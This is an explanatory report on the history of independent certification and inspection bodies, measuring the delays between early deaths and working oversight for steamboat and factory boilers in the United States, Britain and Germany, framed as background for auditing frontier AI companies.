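# How long independent certification bodies took to appear after technological disasters

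## What a certification body is and how the delay is measured

A certification body is a private or public organisation that checks a product, a plant or a company against a written standard and states the result. The safety mark on a kettle or the certificate on a boiler can come from one. Few industries started out with such a body. Manufacturers sold boilers, electrical wiring and medicines for years, and outside organisations began to check these products only after people had died. The delay has ranged from a few weeks to several decades.

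Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that oversight of other technologies often began only after major disasters, and they want outside checks on the leading AI companies in place before one happens. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how long certification bodies took to appear in other industries. To compare those delays, we have to measure each one from the same kind of starting event to the same kind of ending event.

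### Five kinds of checking

The usual vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for NIST, the US standards agency, explains much the same terms. Five of these terms matter for the history of certifiers.

- Testing measures one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. A laboratory pulls at the eyes of a teddy bear to see how much force they take.
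- Inspection is an examination of the thing itself, against detailed rules or, where the rules are general, by professional judgement. The US Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry for correct labels and packaging.
- An audit goes through records and other information to find out how far an organisation meets requirements that somebody fixed beforehand. An auditor reads a cannery's temperature logs.
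- Certification is a formal statement by an outsider that the thing meets the requirements. The Energy Star label on a refrigerator rests on one.
- Accreditation is a statement of the same kind about a checker. An assessor visits the teddy-bear laboratory and confirms that its staff can do the tests.

Testing, inspection and audit produce evidence, and certification is a judgement based on that evidence that a buyer or an insurer can use. In practice these jobs overlap. A boiler inspector who looks over the shell, tests it under pressure and signs a certificate has inspected, tested and certified in one visit. The organisation that sent the inspector counts as a certification body, whatever it is called.

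### Who counts as independent

A manufacturer can test its own kettles, a hotel chain can test them before buying, and a laboratory that neither makes the kettles nor intends to use them can test them too. ISO/IEC call these first-, second- and third-party checking, respectively. An outside consultant who acts for the manufacturer and under its control is still first-party.

According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own declaration generally suits products whose failure does little harm, or markets with penalties and recalls strong enough to keep suppliers honest. The stakes are higher in aviation, where the US regulator, the FAA, was independent of Boeing but relied heavily on the company's own employees. According to Brundage and colleagues, the FAA had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018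 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA's interests perceived "undue pressure" from management.

For measuring the delay, a checker is independent if the firm it checks neither owns nor runs it. A state agency qualifies, because a boilermaker cannot dismiss a government inspector, and ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority. The international standard for product certifiers also allows a certifier to be governmental, with or without regulatory authority, according to ERA's *Certification body*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency. ISO/IEC list regulators that protect consumers as second-party checkers because they represent users, but this matters little for measuring how long makers went unchecked, since such an agency is still outside the maker. However, a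 ministry that runs its own reactors does not count as independent of them.

Writers disagree about what "third party" means, which makes it an unclear label here. In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, McAllister (2012) uses the term for an outside private auditor whom the regulated firm pays. In *Going pro?*, a study of people who check AI systems for a living, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call an auditor with such a contract second-party and reserve "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the firm.

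Bodies that rival firms set up jointly are the hardest to classify. The members run such a body together, and no single member runs it alone. McAllister would class it as second-party, because the checker comes from within the firm's own industry. These bodies pass the ownership test as worded, so the comparison includes them and lists their owners.

A body that depends on fees from the firms it checks is still separate from them and can refuse a certificate, but the fees give it a reason not to. McAllister points out that firms can shop around for a lenient verifier, and that even an honest auditor tends to drift towards the client's view where the rules are ambiguous. Within the certification trade, ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, treats it as well known that certifiers earn their income from their clients and that this is a potential threat to impartiality.

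An experiment in Gujarat, India, indicates how large the threat is. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, followed 473 of these plants for two years. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, roughly $200, which was less than the cost of taking the readings properly. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%.

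The researchers changed the arrangement for a random half of the plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, had technicians repeat some of the readings unannounced, and in the second year tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made the four changes together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. It is good evidence that checking can go badly wrong when clients pay for it, and that outside checkers can become honest without becoming civil servants. So a body counts as independent even if its clients pay it, and who pays it is recorded separately in each case.

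### The four dates

The first serious harm is the first recorded event in which the technology caused deaths or comparable damage in ordinary use, so an explosion in the inventor's workshop does not count. Comparable damage is included for fields such as internet security, where the usual loss is money or private data.

The trigger disaster is the event that contemporaries or historians say led to the body's creation. The founding date is the day a statute, charter or contract created the body.

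The working date needs the most judgement, because new bodies often have a name and an office well before they have any effect. A body counts as working once it passes three tests at the same time.

A certification body must have a written standard. Without one, a manufacturer cannot know in advance what will pass, and two inspectors can reach opposite verdicts on the same machine. The standard must also cover the hazard that caused the harm. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element is no use for judging the whole pot.

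A certification body must cover most of its industry, meaning more than half of the products, plants or firms, depending on which the records list. Brundage and colleagues explain that partial coverage is weak because careless firms can avoid the cost of checking that careful firms bear, and the public remains exposed to the careless firms. They add that a legal mandate has often been necessary to get all firms to take part in product testing.

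Failing a certification body's checks must also have consequences. The manufacturer may face a fine or a closure order, or a gatekeeper such as an insurer, a large buyer or a browser maker may shut the unchecked product out of the market. A body that can only send the manufacturer a letter of complaint does not qualify.

A body can pass all three tests and still check badly. Gujarat's audit scheme would pass them on paper: it had pollution limits, it applied to every plant in the high-risk classes, and a plant that filed no audit faced closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Its audits were still unreliable. The working date marks when a body was able to do its job, and judging how well it did that job requires separate evidence.

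### The three delays, with an invented example

The four dates define three intervals. The first-harm delay runs from the first serious harm to the founding date, the trigger delay from the trigger disaster to the founding date, and the building time from the founding date to the working date.

In an imaginary example, fumes from a paraffin heater kill a family in their sleep in 1900, the first recorded deaths from such a heater. More deaths follow most winters, one or two at a time, and newspapers give each a paragraph. In 1938 a heater sets fire to a dance hall and 90 people die. In 1940 a group of fire insurers opens a laboratory to test heaters. The laboratory publishes its standard in 1943, but few manufacturers follow it until 1951, when the big department stores stop stocking heaters without the laboratory's mark. 1955 is the first year in which more than half of the heaters on sale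 have passed the test.

| Delay | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-harm delay | First deaths, 1900 | Laboratory opens, 1940 | 40 years |
| Trigger delay | Dance-hall fire, 1938 | Laboratory opens, 1940 | 2 years |
| Building time | Laboratory opens, 1940 | All three tests met, 1955 | 15 years |

The laboratory's official history would cite the trigger delay of two years, and a campaigner for stricter rules would cite the first-harm delay of 40. Both figures are correct, but only the first-harm delay includes the 38 years between the first deaths and the fire. Someone shopping for a heater would care about a longer interval, the first-harm delay plus the building time, because it took 55 years from the first deaths until a heater on sale was more likely than not to have passed a test.

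The working date in the example is 1955 because coverage was the last test to be met. Coverage passed 50% four years after the department stores acted. If they had acted in 1943 and coverage had grown at the same pace, the building time would have been about 7 years instead of 15, and the other two figures would not have changed.

Early deaths from a new machine may be recorded as ordinary accidents, which makes the harm seem to start later than it did and the first-harm delay seem shorter. The trigger delay is distorted by hindsight, because a disaster is called the trigger only if a body followed it, and earlier disasters that led to nothing are left out. If an equally deadly fire in 1921 had led to no new body, the trigger delay would still be two years. The trigger delay therefore tends to make the institutions of the day look more responsive than they were, and it should never be used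 alone. The start of the building time is more reliable than its end, since founding documents are dated but coverage often has to be estimated.

### How the cases were chosen

The comparison covers six fields: boilers, electrical equipment, medicines, nuclear and chemical plants, internet security, and garment factories. In each, people were seriously harmed or lost substantial money or data, and a checker from outside the individual firm eventually appeared. The dates are documented well enough to debate. The selection is deliberately broad, so that a pattern across all six is less likely to be a quirk of one branch of engineering. It covers two centuries and several countries, and includes both public agencies and private bodies with different funding sources.

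Because the cases were chosen this way, every one ends with a certifier. Industries that hurt people and never got one are missing, and they have the longest waits because their waits have not ended. Leaving them out can make the average delay look much shorter. If five industries got a certifier after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, their average delay would be 30 years. Including five more that had each gone 60 years without one would raise the average to at least 45 years, and it would keep rising for as long as those five had none. Statisticians can correct for unfinished waits, but they need a list of the industries that still have no certifier, and nobody keeps one.

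There is also a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Where an outside checker was in place before a technology hurt anyone, there was no delay to measure, so the quickest responses are missing too. Dates from the six fields can show how long certifiers took to appear where they did, and can suggest why some appeared sooner than others, but they can't show how likely a harmful technology is to get a certifier at all.

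## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1852

Robert Fulton put the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson River in 1807. On 9 June 1816, a boiler burst on the steamboat *Washington* during a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, and scalding water killed several of the crew. According to *The Future Of An Explosion*, a history in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, this was the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat. This report counts it as the first serious harm because a trip on an open river with a crew aboard is closer to ordinary use than to a workshop experiment.

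A steamboat boiler was an iron cylinder with a fire at one end and flues that carried hot gas through the water inside. Boats on the Ohio and the Mississippi needed high steam pressure to get upstream, and 185 of the 230 explosions over the next three decades happened on western rivers. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine and stopped when the boat did. The water could then fall low enough for the metal to overheat and weaken (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Their paper, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) cites a later count of 2,221 for roughly the same period.

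In 1817, Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel on steamboat boiler explosions. The panel could not work out the cause, but it recommended that each boiler have two safety valves, one locked against tampering, and pass a strength test like the one gunmakers used on barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice.

In May 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives considered a bill to ban high-pressure engines but did not pass it. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and several states followed, but these laws had little effect because boats kept leaving the states' waters. On 24 February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis, killing about 60. The House then told Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to find out what was causing the explosions.

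### What the Franklin Institute disproved

Ingham gave about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts that had already begun its own inquiry. The money was the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, experimented on a small glass boiler and a larger iron one, and blew up others in a quarry outside the city.

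Bache's team showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside an overheated boiler, as many engineers believed when they blamed explosions on the hydrogen. When the team let cold water into an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. This contradicted another popular theory, that the water would flash into steam at enormous pressure. The team also burst a boiler by raising the pressure slowly, although western steamboat men thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could do so.

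These results made explosions seem much less mysterious. Overheating weakened the metal, and a steady rise in pressure could then burst the boiler. An inspector could look for weak iron, faulty valves and a poor water supply. The Institute recommended inspection and certification of boilers, with minimum standards for equipment and crews and penalties for breaking them. It delivered its findings to the House in 1836 and 1837, but Congress did not act on them.

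### Why Congress waited

Ignorance of why boilers exploded explains only part of the delay in regulation, though Bernhardt considers it the main obstacle. It mattered in the early years, when a House committee doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how a steamboat should be built. But the Philadelphia panel had proposed locked valves and pressure tests in 1817 without knowing the cause, and France was already using both. Ignorance also cannot explain why Congress delayed acting on the Institute's findings, or why it took until 1852 to write a proper boiler standard into law.

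*Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, attributes the delay in regulation mainly to doubts about whether Congress had the power to interfere with private property. The historian John G. Burke made a similar argument in 1966. The legal scholar Mashaw (2008) is more convincing, because he checked Burke's sources and found the evidence weak. The House committee of 1832 did raise a constitutional objection, but soon dropped it and drafted a bill requiring boiler tests every three months. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1824 that Congress could regulate navigation, and constitutional arguments were "noticeably absent" from the debates on the two steamboat Acts.

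The owners' opposition is easier to document. Ingham's investigators met owners and officers who refused to help. In 1831 a customs surveyor repeatedly visited a steamboat in New York harbour, but her captain was always absent or indisposed. Owners complained to Congress in 1840 that it was regulating them while their boats were getting safer, and later figures confirm that the boats were getting safer. Between disasters, Congress probably had little reason to oppose the owners.

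On 25 April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle*, a steamboat famous for her speed, exploded just after she picked up passengers above Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151, while *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81. The next day the mayor of Cincinnati held a meeting that called on Congress to act. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill in January, at President Van Buren's urging, but the House had refused to act on it. After the explosion the House acted, and the first Act became law on 7 July, 73 days after the disaster. Congress could act that quickly partly because it had been arguing over steamboat bills for 14 years.

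### The inspectors of 1838

Under Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, a steamboat owner asked the local federal judge to appoint an inspector, who examined the boiler and signed a certificate giving its age and his opinion of whether it was "sound and fit for use". The owner paid him $5, took one copy of the certificate to the customs office to get a licence, and posted the other on board. Owners had to have the boiler inspected again every six months, and the penalty for running without a licence was $500.

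The Act set no criteria for judging whether a boiler was sound. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, according to Langlois and colleagues, and even a careful visual inspection was nearly useless without a pressure test.

In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents asked customs officers and others what had gone wrong, and Mashaw summarises their answers. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the men who applied to be inspectors. A steamboat passed through many districts, so its captain could choose the most lenient inspector along the route. Inspectors lived on the $5 fees and competed for them, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

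Congress had counted on the courts to deter carelessness. Under the Act, a crewman whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour, and any explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases under the Act in ten years and won nine. Six of the nine people convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. No private body enforced boiler safety either, since by 1842 insurers had stopped covering steamboats against boiler explosions.

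### The inspectors of 1852

On 30 August 1852, the U.S. Congress passed a second Act, which set up what became the Steamboat Inspection Service. The Act addressed most of the faults the commissioner had listed.

| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose inspectors | A federal judge, when an owner applied | A supervising inspector, a judge and a customs officer together |
| Inspector's pay | $5 per boiler inspection, from the owner | A salary of $200 to $2,000 a year, from the Treasury |
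| Boiler inspection | Every six months, by any method | Every year, with a water-pressure test |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch (psi) for a standard new boiler |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire skilled ones | Inspectors examined and licensed them each year |
| After a refusal | Nothing to stop the owner trying another inspector | No new inspection until the owner fixed the faults |

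For the water-pressure test, an inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split instead of exploding. The 110 psi limit applied to a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across and built of quarter-inch iron, and inspectors adjusted it for other sizes. They could also have one safety valve placed out of the crew's reach, much as the Philadelphia panel had proposed 35 years earlier.

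Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, depending on the boat's size, but the money went to the Treasury, and an inspector earned the same whether he passed or failed a boat. The researchers in Gujarat changed auditors' pay in much the same way. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw the local inspectors and heard appeals. An inspector who knowingly signed a false certificate faced a fine or up to six months in prison.

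By this time the owners were no longer united. Langlois and colleagues report that east coast owners tended to oppose the bill, while western owners wanted a new inspection system and pressed for engineers to be licensed. Licensing may have appealed to the western owners because it shifted some of the cost of training onto the engineers and the government. Opponents won some exemptions. An engineer who had worked for the Act wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* in August 1853 that its framers had left out ferries because they feared that opposition from "Mr. Vanderbilt and others" would defeat the whole bill. The Act also exempted tugs and small canal steamers, and freight boats stayed under the old system.

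Enforcement was uneven. Boats on the western rivers usually ran their boilers at 175 to 200 psi, and Bernhardt found that inspectors after 1852 were satisfied if they could keep boats to 170, far above the standard in the Act.

### Did inspection make the boats safer?

The engineer who wrote to Scientific American claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since the Act took effect there in January 1853, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. He was not neutral, and his 1852 figure probably includes deaths from fires and collisions. Based on the rates in Langlois and colleagues, boiler explosions on the western rivers killed 238 people in all of 1852, 10 in 1853 and 114 in 1854. The improvement was real, but part of the 1853 drop was luck, since deaths rose again the next year.

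To separate the laws from luck and from the general trend, Langlois and colleagues used yearly figures for the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They divided the number of explosions by person-miles, meaning the total distance travelled by everyone aboard, passengers and crew. They then fitted this equation:

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × ln(average age of the boats) + d × ln(average number of people aboard) + e × L

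L is 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853, so e measures how much the rate changed once the second Act was in force, after allowing for the trend, the age of the fleet and crowding. For explosions, the estimate of e was −1.049. Because the equation uses logarithms, the rate after the Act was exp(−1.049), or 0.35, times what it would otherwise have been, a reduction of about 65%. For deaths, the estimate was −1.755, a reduction of about 83%. Both estimates are statistically significant at the 1% level.

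A similar term for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant. With so few years of data, the method could miss a small benefit, but the results provide no evidence that 14 years of certificates prevented any explosions.

The 1852 result might also reflect other changes around that time. Around 1850 many boats got glass water gauges, stronger boiler heads and a separate pump that kept feeding water while the boat was docked. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings, which few people on the rivers had seen. Langlois and colleagues repeated their test as if the law had come in 1848 or 1850, and found no significant drop at either date. That makes the Act the likelier cause, but the analysis uses only 36 yearly figures and has no comparison group of similar boats without inspection.

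Langlois and colleagues also disagree with Burke about the years before regulation. Burke argued that the unregulated industry was failing, and that public outcry and expert advice eventually overcame the belief that owners' self-interest was enough to keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues found that travel had been getting safer all along. Their figures average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 23 in 1833–37 and 9 in 1847–51. The rate fell by roughly 8% a year before the 1838 Act and by 6 or 7% a year after it. It then dropped to about 2 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853–57.

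Both accounts can be true, because river traffic grew about 36-fold between 1825 and 1851. Each mile became far less dangerous, but explosions rose from 4 in 1825 to 10 in 1851 and deaths from 30 to 150, so newspaper readers saw a rising toll. Still, the figures count against Burke's picture of a system out of control, and they suggest that the explosion rate would have kept falling without any law. Langlois and colleagues extended the pre-1852 trend and found that the actual rate was 77% below it in 1853 but only 42% below it by 1860. On that projection, much of the effect of inspection was to bring forward an improvement that would have come later anyway.

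Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have improved safety more than the inspectors did. They don't test this, and their strongest result is for the inspectors' effect on safety.

### The three delays

| Delay | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-harm delay | *Washington*, 9 June 1816 | First Act, 7 July 1838 | 22 years |
| Trigger delay | *Moselle*, 25 April 1838 | First Act, 7 July 1838 | 73 days |
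| Building time | First Act, 7 July 1838 | Second Act in force nationwide, 1 March 1853 | 14 years 8 months |

The 1838 Act counts as the founding of the certification body because it created outside inspectors and required every steamboat to have a certificate from them. On paper, it covered more boats than the 1852 Act. But it set no written standard, and an owner whose boat failed an inspection could look for another inspector, so the body was not yet working.

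The second Act set the standard and penalized failure to meet it. It took effect on the main western rivers on 1 January 1853 and everywhere else on 1 March. Coverage is the least certain of the three tests because it depends on passenger steamers having outnumbered the exempt boats. The inspectors' later failures, including the *Sultana* disaster of 1865, concern how well they did their job.

One could also reasonably date the body from August 1852, when a salaried service with its own supervisors first existed. The first-harm delay would then be 36 years, the trigger delay 14 years and the building time six months. Either way, almost 37 years passed between the deaths on the *Washington* and the day the new inspection rules applied in every district.

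## Factory boilers in Britain, Germany and the United States

The steamboat inspectors of 1852 had no authority over the boilers that drove American mills. In Britain, Parliament passed safety laws for railways in 1840 and for passenger steamships in 1851, but a mill owner could still put a boiler under a crowded workroom and run it at any pressure he liked. Between 1855 and 1866, businessmen in Britain, Germany and the United States each set up a private body to inspect land boilers. The three countries differed much more in how long inspection took to reach most boilers than in when these bodies appeared.

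### Explosions in British factories

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 psi and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick and other engineers began to use pressures above 30 psi. High-pressure boilers were economical, and by the 1840s Britain had thousands of them, often in the care of people who did not understand them. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes attendants who laid bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Bartrip's figures come from a parliamentary committee of 1870.

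| Decade | Explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 21 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 118 |
| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 338 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 588 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 926 |

From about 1840 to 1869, deaths from boiler explosions grew faster than the horsepower of fixed engines. Part of the rise reflects the spread of steam power, and the early figures are almost certainly too low. Between 1863 and 1868, boiler explosions killed 390 people, compared with 244 passengers killed on the railways.

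Until the 1880s the only official inquiry into an explosion was a coroner's inquest, and a coroner could act only if somebody had died. William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who often gave evidence at inquests, complained that jurors knew little about boilers and most witnesses knew less. Juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, which owners often took "as a licence for a repetition of neglect". A coroner could call an engineer, but it was unclear who should pay him. In 1869 jurors at Oxford asked for a scientific investigation, but the coroner replied that he had no authority to pay for one. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boiler explosions were the other's responsibility.

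Lawsuits were little threat to owners either. Under the doctrine of common employment, an injured worker could not win damages from his employer if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident. As a boiler-maker told MPs in 1871, "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

### The Manchester association

At an inquest in Stockport in 1851, Fairbairn proposed an association, under local or national government, that would keep registers of boilers and their safety. By 1853 his plan no longer involved government. On 23 January 1855, with 271 steam users enrolled, he formally launched what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. The Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* dates the association's start to 1854, when Fairbairn was still recruiting members.

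Any firm within 35 miles of Manchester could join for £2, plus 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The association's inspectors examined the boilers regularly and gave the member a written report after each visit, but they could only advise. The association kept a copy of each report. The boiler owners jointly ran and paid for the association, so it was independent of any single firm but not of the owners as a group. They also had a political motive. Fairbairn wrote that the association would remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Bartrip suspects that Lancashire mill owners, alarmed by the factory inspectors, exaggerated the threat of government inspection.

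Fairbairn's supporters had invited 635 steam users to join, but fewer than half did. Some stayed away because the association paid nothing if a boiler burst after inspection. From 1859 rival companies sold insurance and inspection together. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

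Insurance did not always lead to careful inspection. Owners often insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get cheap inspections, and insurers with so little at risk sometimes did not inspect.

Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870. Estimates of the national total ranged from 100,000 to 200,000, so coverage was below 20% and may have been below 10%. The boilers most in need of inspection were probably among those not covered, because careful owners were the most likely to join an inspection association or buy insurance. Failing an inspection had few consequences for an owner. The chairman of Hiller's company told MPs that it could refuse to renew a policy but could not condemn a boiler, and that some owners kept using boilers it had rejected, sometimes with disastrous results.

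### Why Parliament did not require inspection

In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill for the Board of Trade to set up a national inspection system. The directors of one boiler insurer came to London to lobby against it, and the MPs withdrew it without a debate. A select committee examined the question in 1870. Its chairman sat on the Manchester association's committee, and nine of the select committee's members represented Lancashire seats.

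The select committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871. It thought inspection could prevent too few explosions to justify making it compulsory, and that owners would take less care once an inspector seemed responsible for safety. It recommended instead that an owner whose boiler burst have to prove that the cause was beyond his control, and that officials investigate every explosion.

The trade unions took up the issue in 1875, but they mainly wanted the government to test and license boiler attendants. After an explosion at Batley in Yorkshire killed 16 people, Parliament passed the Boiler Explosions Act on 12 July 1882. The Act required explosions to be reported to the Board of Trade, which could inquire into their causes, but it did not require preventive inspections. According to the Science Museum Group, the Manchester association drafted the bill, and its president sponsored it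 in the Commons. A further Act in 1890 only extended the inquiries to more kinds of boiler. Compulsory periodic examination in factories is usually dated to 1901.

Bartrip concludes that the association's inspection service "almost certainly" delayed government intervention. The lobbying of 1869 and the make-up of the select committee support his conclusion. But the two government departments did not want the job anyway, and by 1882 deaths from explosions had fallen to 37, about half the yearly average of the 1860s.

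### Mannheim and the German associations

On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four other men. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history, water had escaped through a crack in the shell that an inspection could have found. Baden had no boiler inspections. On 6 January 1866, 343 days after the explosion, 22 businessmen founded a society in Mannheim to inspect and insure boilers. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* says they followed the English model.

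Few owners joined at first. In 1868 Baden's trade ministry called on all of them to join, and the society could then afford an engineer. Carl Isambert started work on 13 October 1868, almost three years after the society was founded. On his first tour he found badly designed boilers, wedged safety valves and owners who did not know how to run their equipment safely. A year later he reported that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

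Baden then made inspection compulsory with a law of 22 January 1874, reprinted in Schlusser's *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen Vorschriften im Grossherzogthum Baden*, an 1889 collection of building and fire rules. Every boiler owner had to admit official inspectors and pay for their visits, and anyone who kept an unsafe boiler running faced a fine of up to 600 marks or up to three months in prison. Under an ordinance of 14 March, a new boiler had to be checked before use, and if its owner belonged to an association, the association's engineers checked it instead of the state's expert. A page from a Baden state handbook, *Dampfkessel-Ueberwachung*, lists four railway engineers as the state's inspectors and records that the Mannheim society's inspections had official force.

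In Prussia the state had acted first. Poerschke's *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* (1911) traces Prussia's boiler rules to a royal order of 1831. A law of 7 May 1856 added regular inspections by the state's district building officers, so Prussia had a certification body almost ten years before Mannheim did. But these officers checked only that the safety devices worked while the boiler was running. Finding corrosion or cracks inside meant shutting the boiler down and climbing in, and owners in some places formed associations to add these internal examinations.

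Germany had about twenty of these associations within ten years of the founding in Mannheim. Textile manufacturers in Elberfeld and Barmen founded one on 31 October 1872, which grew into the testing company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein* (technical inspection association), a name the boiler associations took in the 1930s.

Some German states began accepting associations' inspections in place of their own. In Oldenburg, in the north-west, the *Bekanntmachung des Staatsministeriums* of 1894, published in the Gesetzblatt für das Herzogthum Oldenburg, allowed the ministry to exempt an association's members from regular state inspection if the association monitored their boilers carefully. The association's engineers then did the required checks. A fixed boiler needed an external inspection every two years, and an internal inspection and a water-pressure test every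 six. The association had to report its results every year and notify the state whenever a boiler came under or left its supervision. The ministry could withdraw the exemption at any time. In exceptional cases it could also exempt a single company that had suitable arrangements of its own, which was a return to first-party checking.

Around 1900 the German states began to hand over boiler inspection more generally. The states saved money, and the owners kept state officials out of their factories.

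TÜV Rheinland credits the associations with making boilers safer. Germany had 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in 1879, or 3 per 10,000. Twenty years later it had 14 among 140,000, or 1 per 10,000.

British figures suggest that inspection was only part of the reason German boilers became safer, and that they would probably have become safer even without the associations. Britain had no compulsory inspection, but its explosion rate was similar to Germany's. It had 46 explosions in 1879, or between 2.3 and 4.6 per 10,000 boilers if it still had the 100,000 to 200,000 boilers that witnesses estimated in 1870. The comparison is rough because the two countries may have counted explosions differently. The number of British explosions also fell, from 52 in 1878 to 38 in 1885, while the number of boilers grew. Bartrip points to stronger steel and better riveting as well as private inspection.

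### How insurance paid for inspection in America

In 1857 a group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science in everyday life. They often discussed boiler explosions, since the United States had almost one every four days in the 1850s. According to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (now HSB), the club spent much of its time on a plan to combine inspection with insurance. The Civil War interrupted this work. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,800 people by HSB's count. On 30 June 1866 former members of the club and others founded HSB.

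A factory owner's single premium for a Hartford policy covered both the inspector's visits and the cost of any explosion. The club had expected insurance both to give owners a reason to accept inspection and to guarantee its quality. Hartford might have to pay for the damage if it passed a bad boiler, whereas the steamboat inspectors of 1838 had usually lost nothing by doing so.

In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed a report from an insurer, almost certainly Hartford, that inspected boilers and had 2,500 in its care. When a plate ruptured on one of these boilers in Providence, the company sent an inspector at once and paid for the repair.

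But factory owners did not have to buy a policy, and inspection remained rare. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the United States between 1880 and 1890, when the country had about 100,000 in service.

### From the Grover explosion to a national code

On 20 March 1905 an old boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof and knocked over a water tower. Part of the building collapsed, the wreckage caught fire, and 58 people died.

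An inspector had examined the boiler the previous December and found it in apparently good condition. A factory official said the engineer took his orders about pressure from the Hartford company. After the explosion, inspectors found a crack in a lap joint, a seam where two overlapping plates are riveted together. A Hartford manager said nobody could have discovered the defect, and a judge agreed. If they were right, more inspections of the same kind would not have helped. Boilers needed to be built differently, which required rules for manufacturers.

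After another fatal explosion at a shoe factory in Lynn in December 1906, the governor of Massachusetts demanded prompt action. A Board of Boiler Rules drafted three pages of requirements, and the state passed its boiler law in 1907 despite manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference".

Other states wrote their own rules, and a boiler sold in several states needed approval in each. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps on it.

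In 1911 Edward Meier, who ran a boiler-making company and was president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), proposed a common boiler code. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it, and ASME published the 114-page code in 1915. Manufacturers had opposed the Massachusetts rules only a few years earlier. They probably changed their minds because a single national code was cheaper to follow than a different one in every state.

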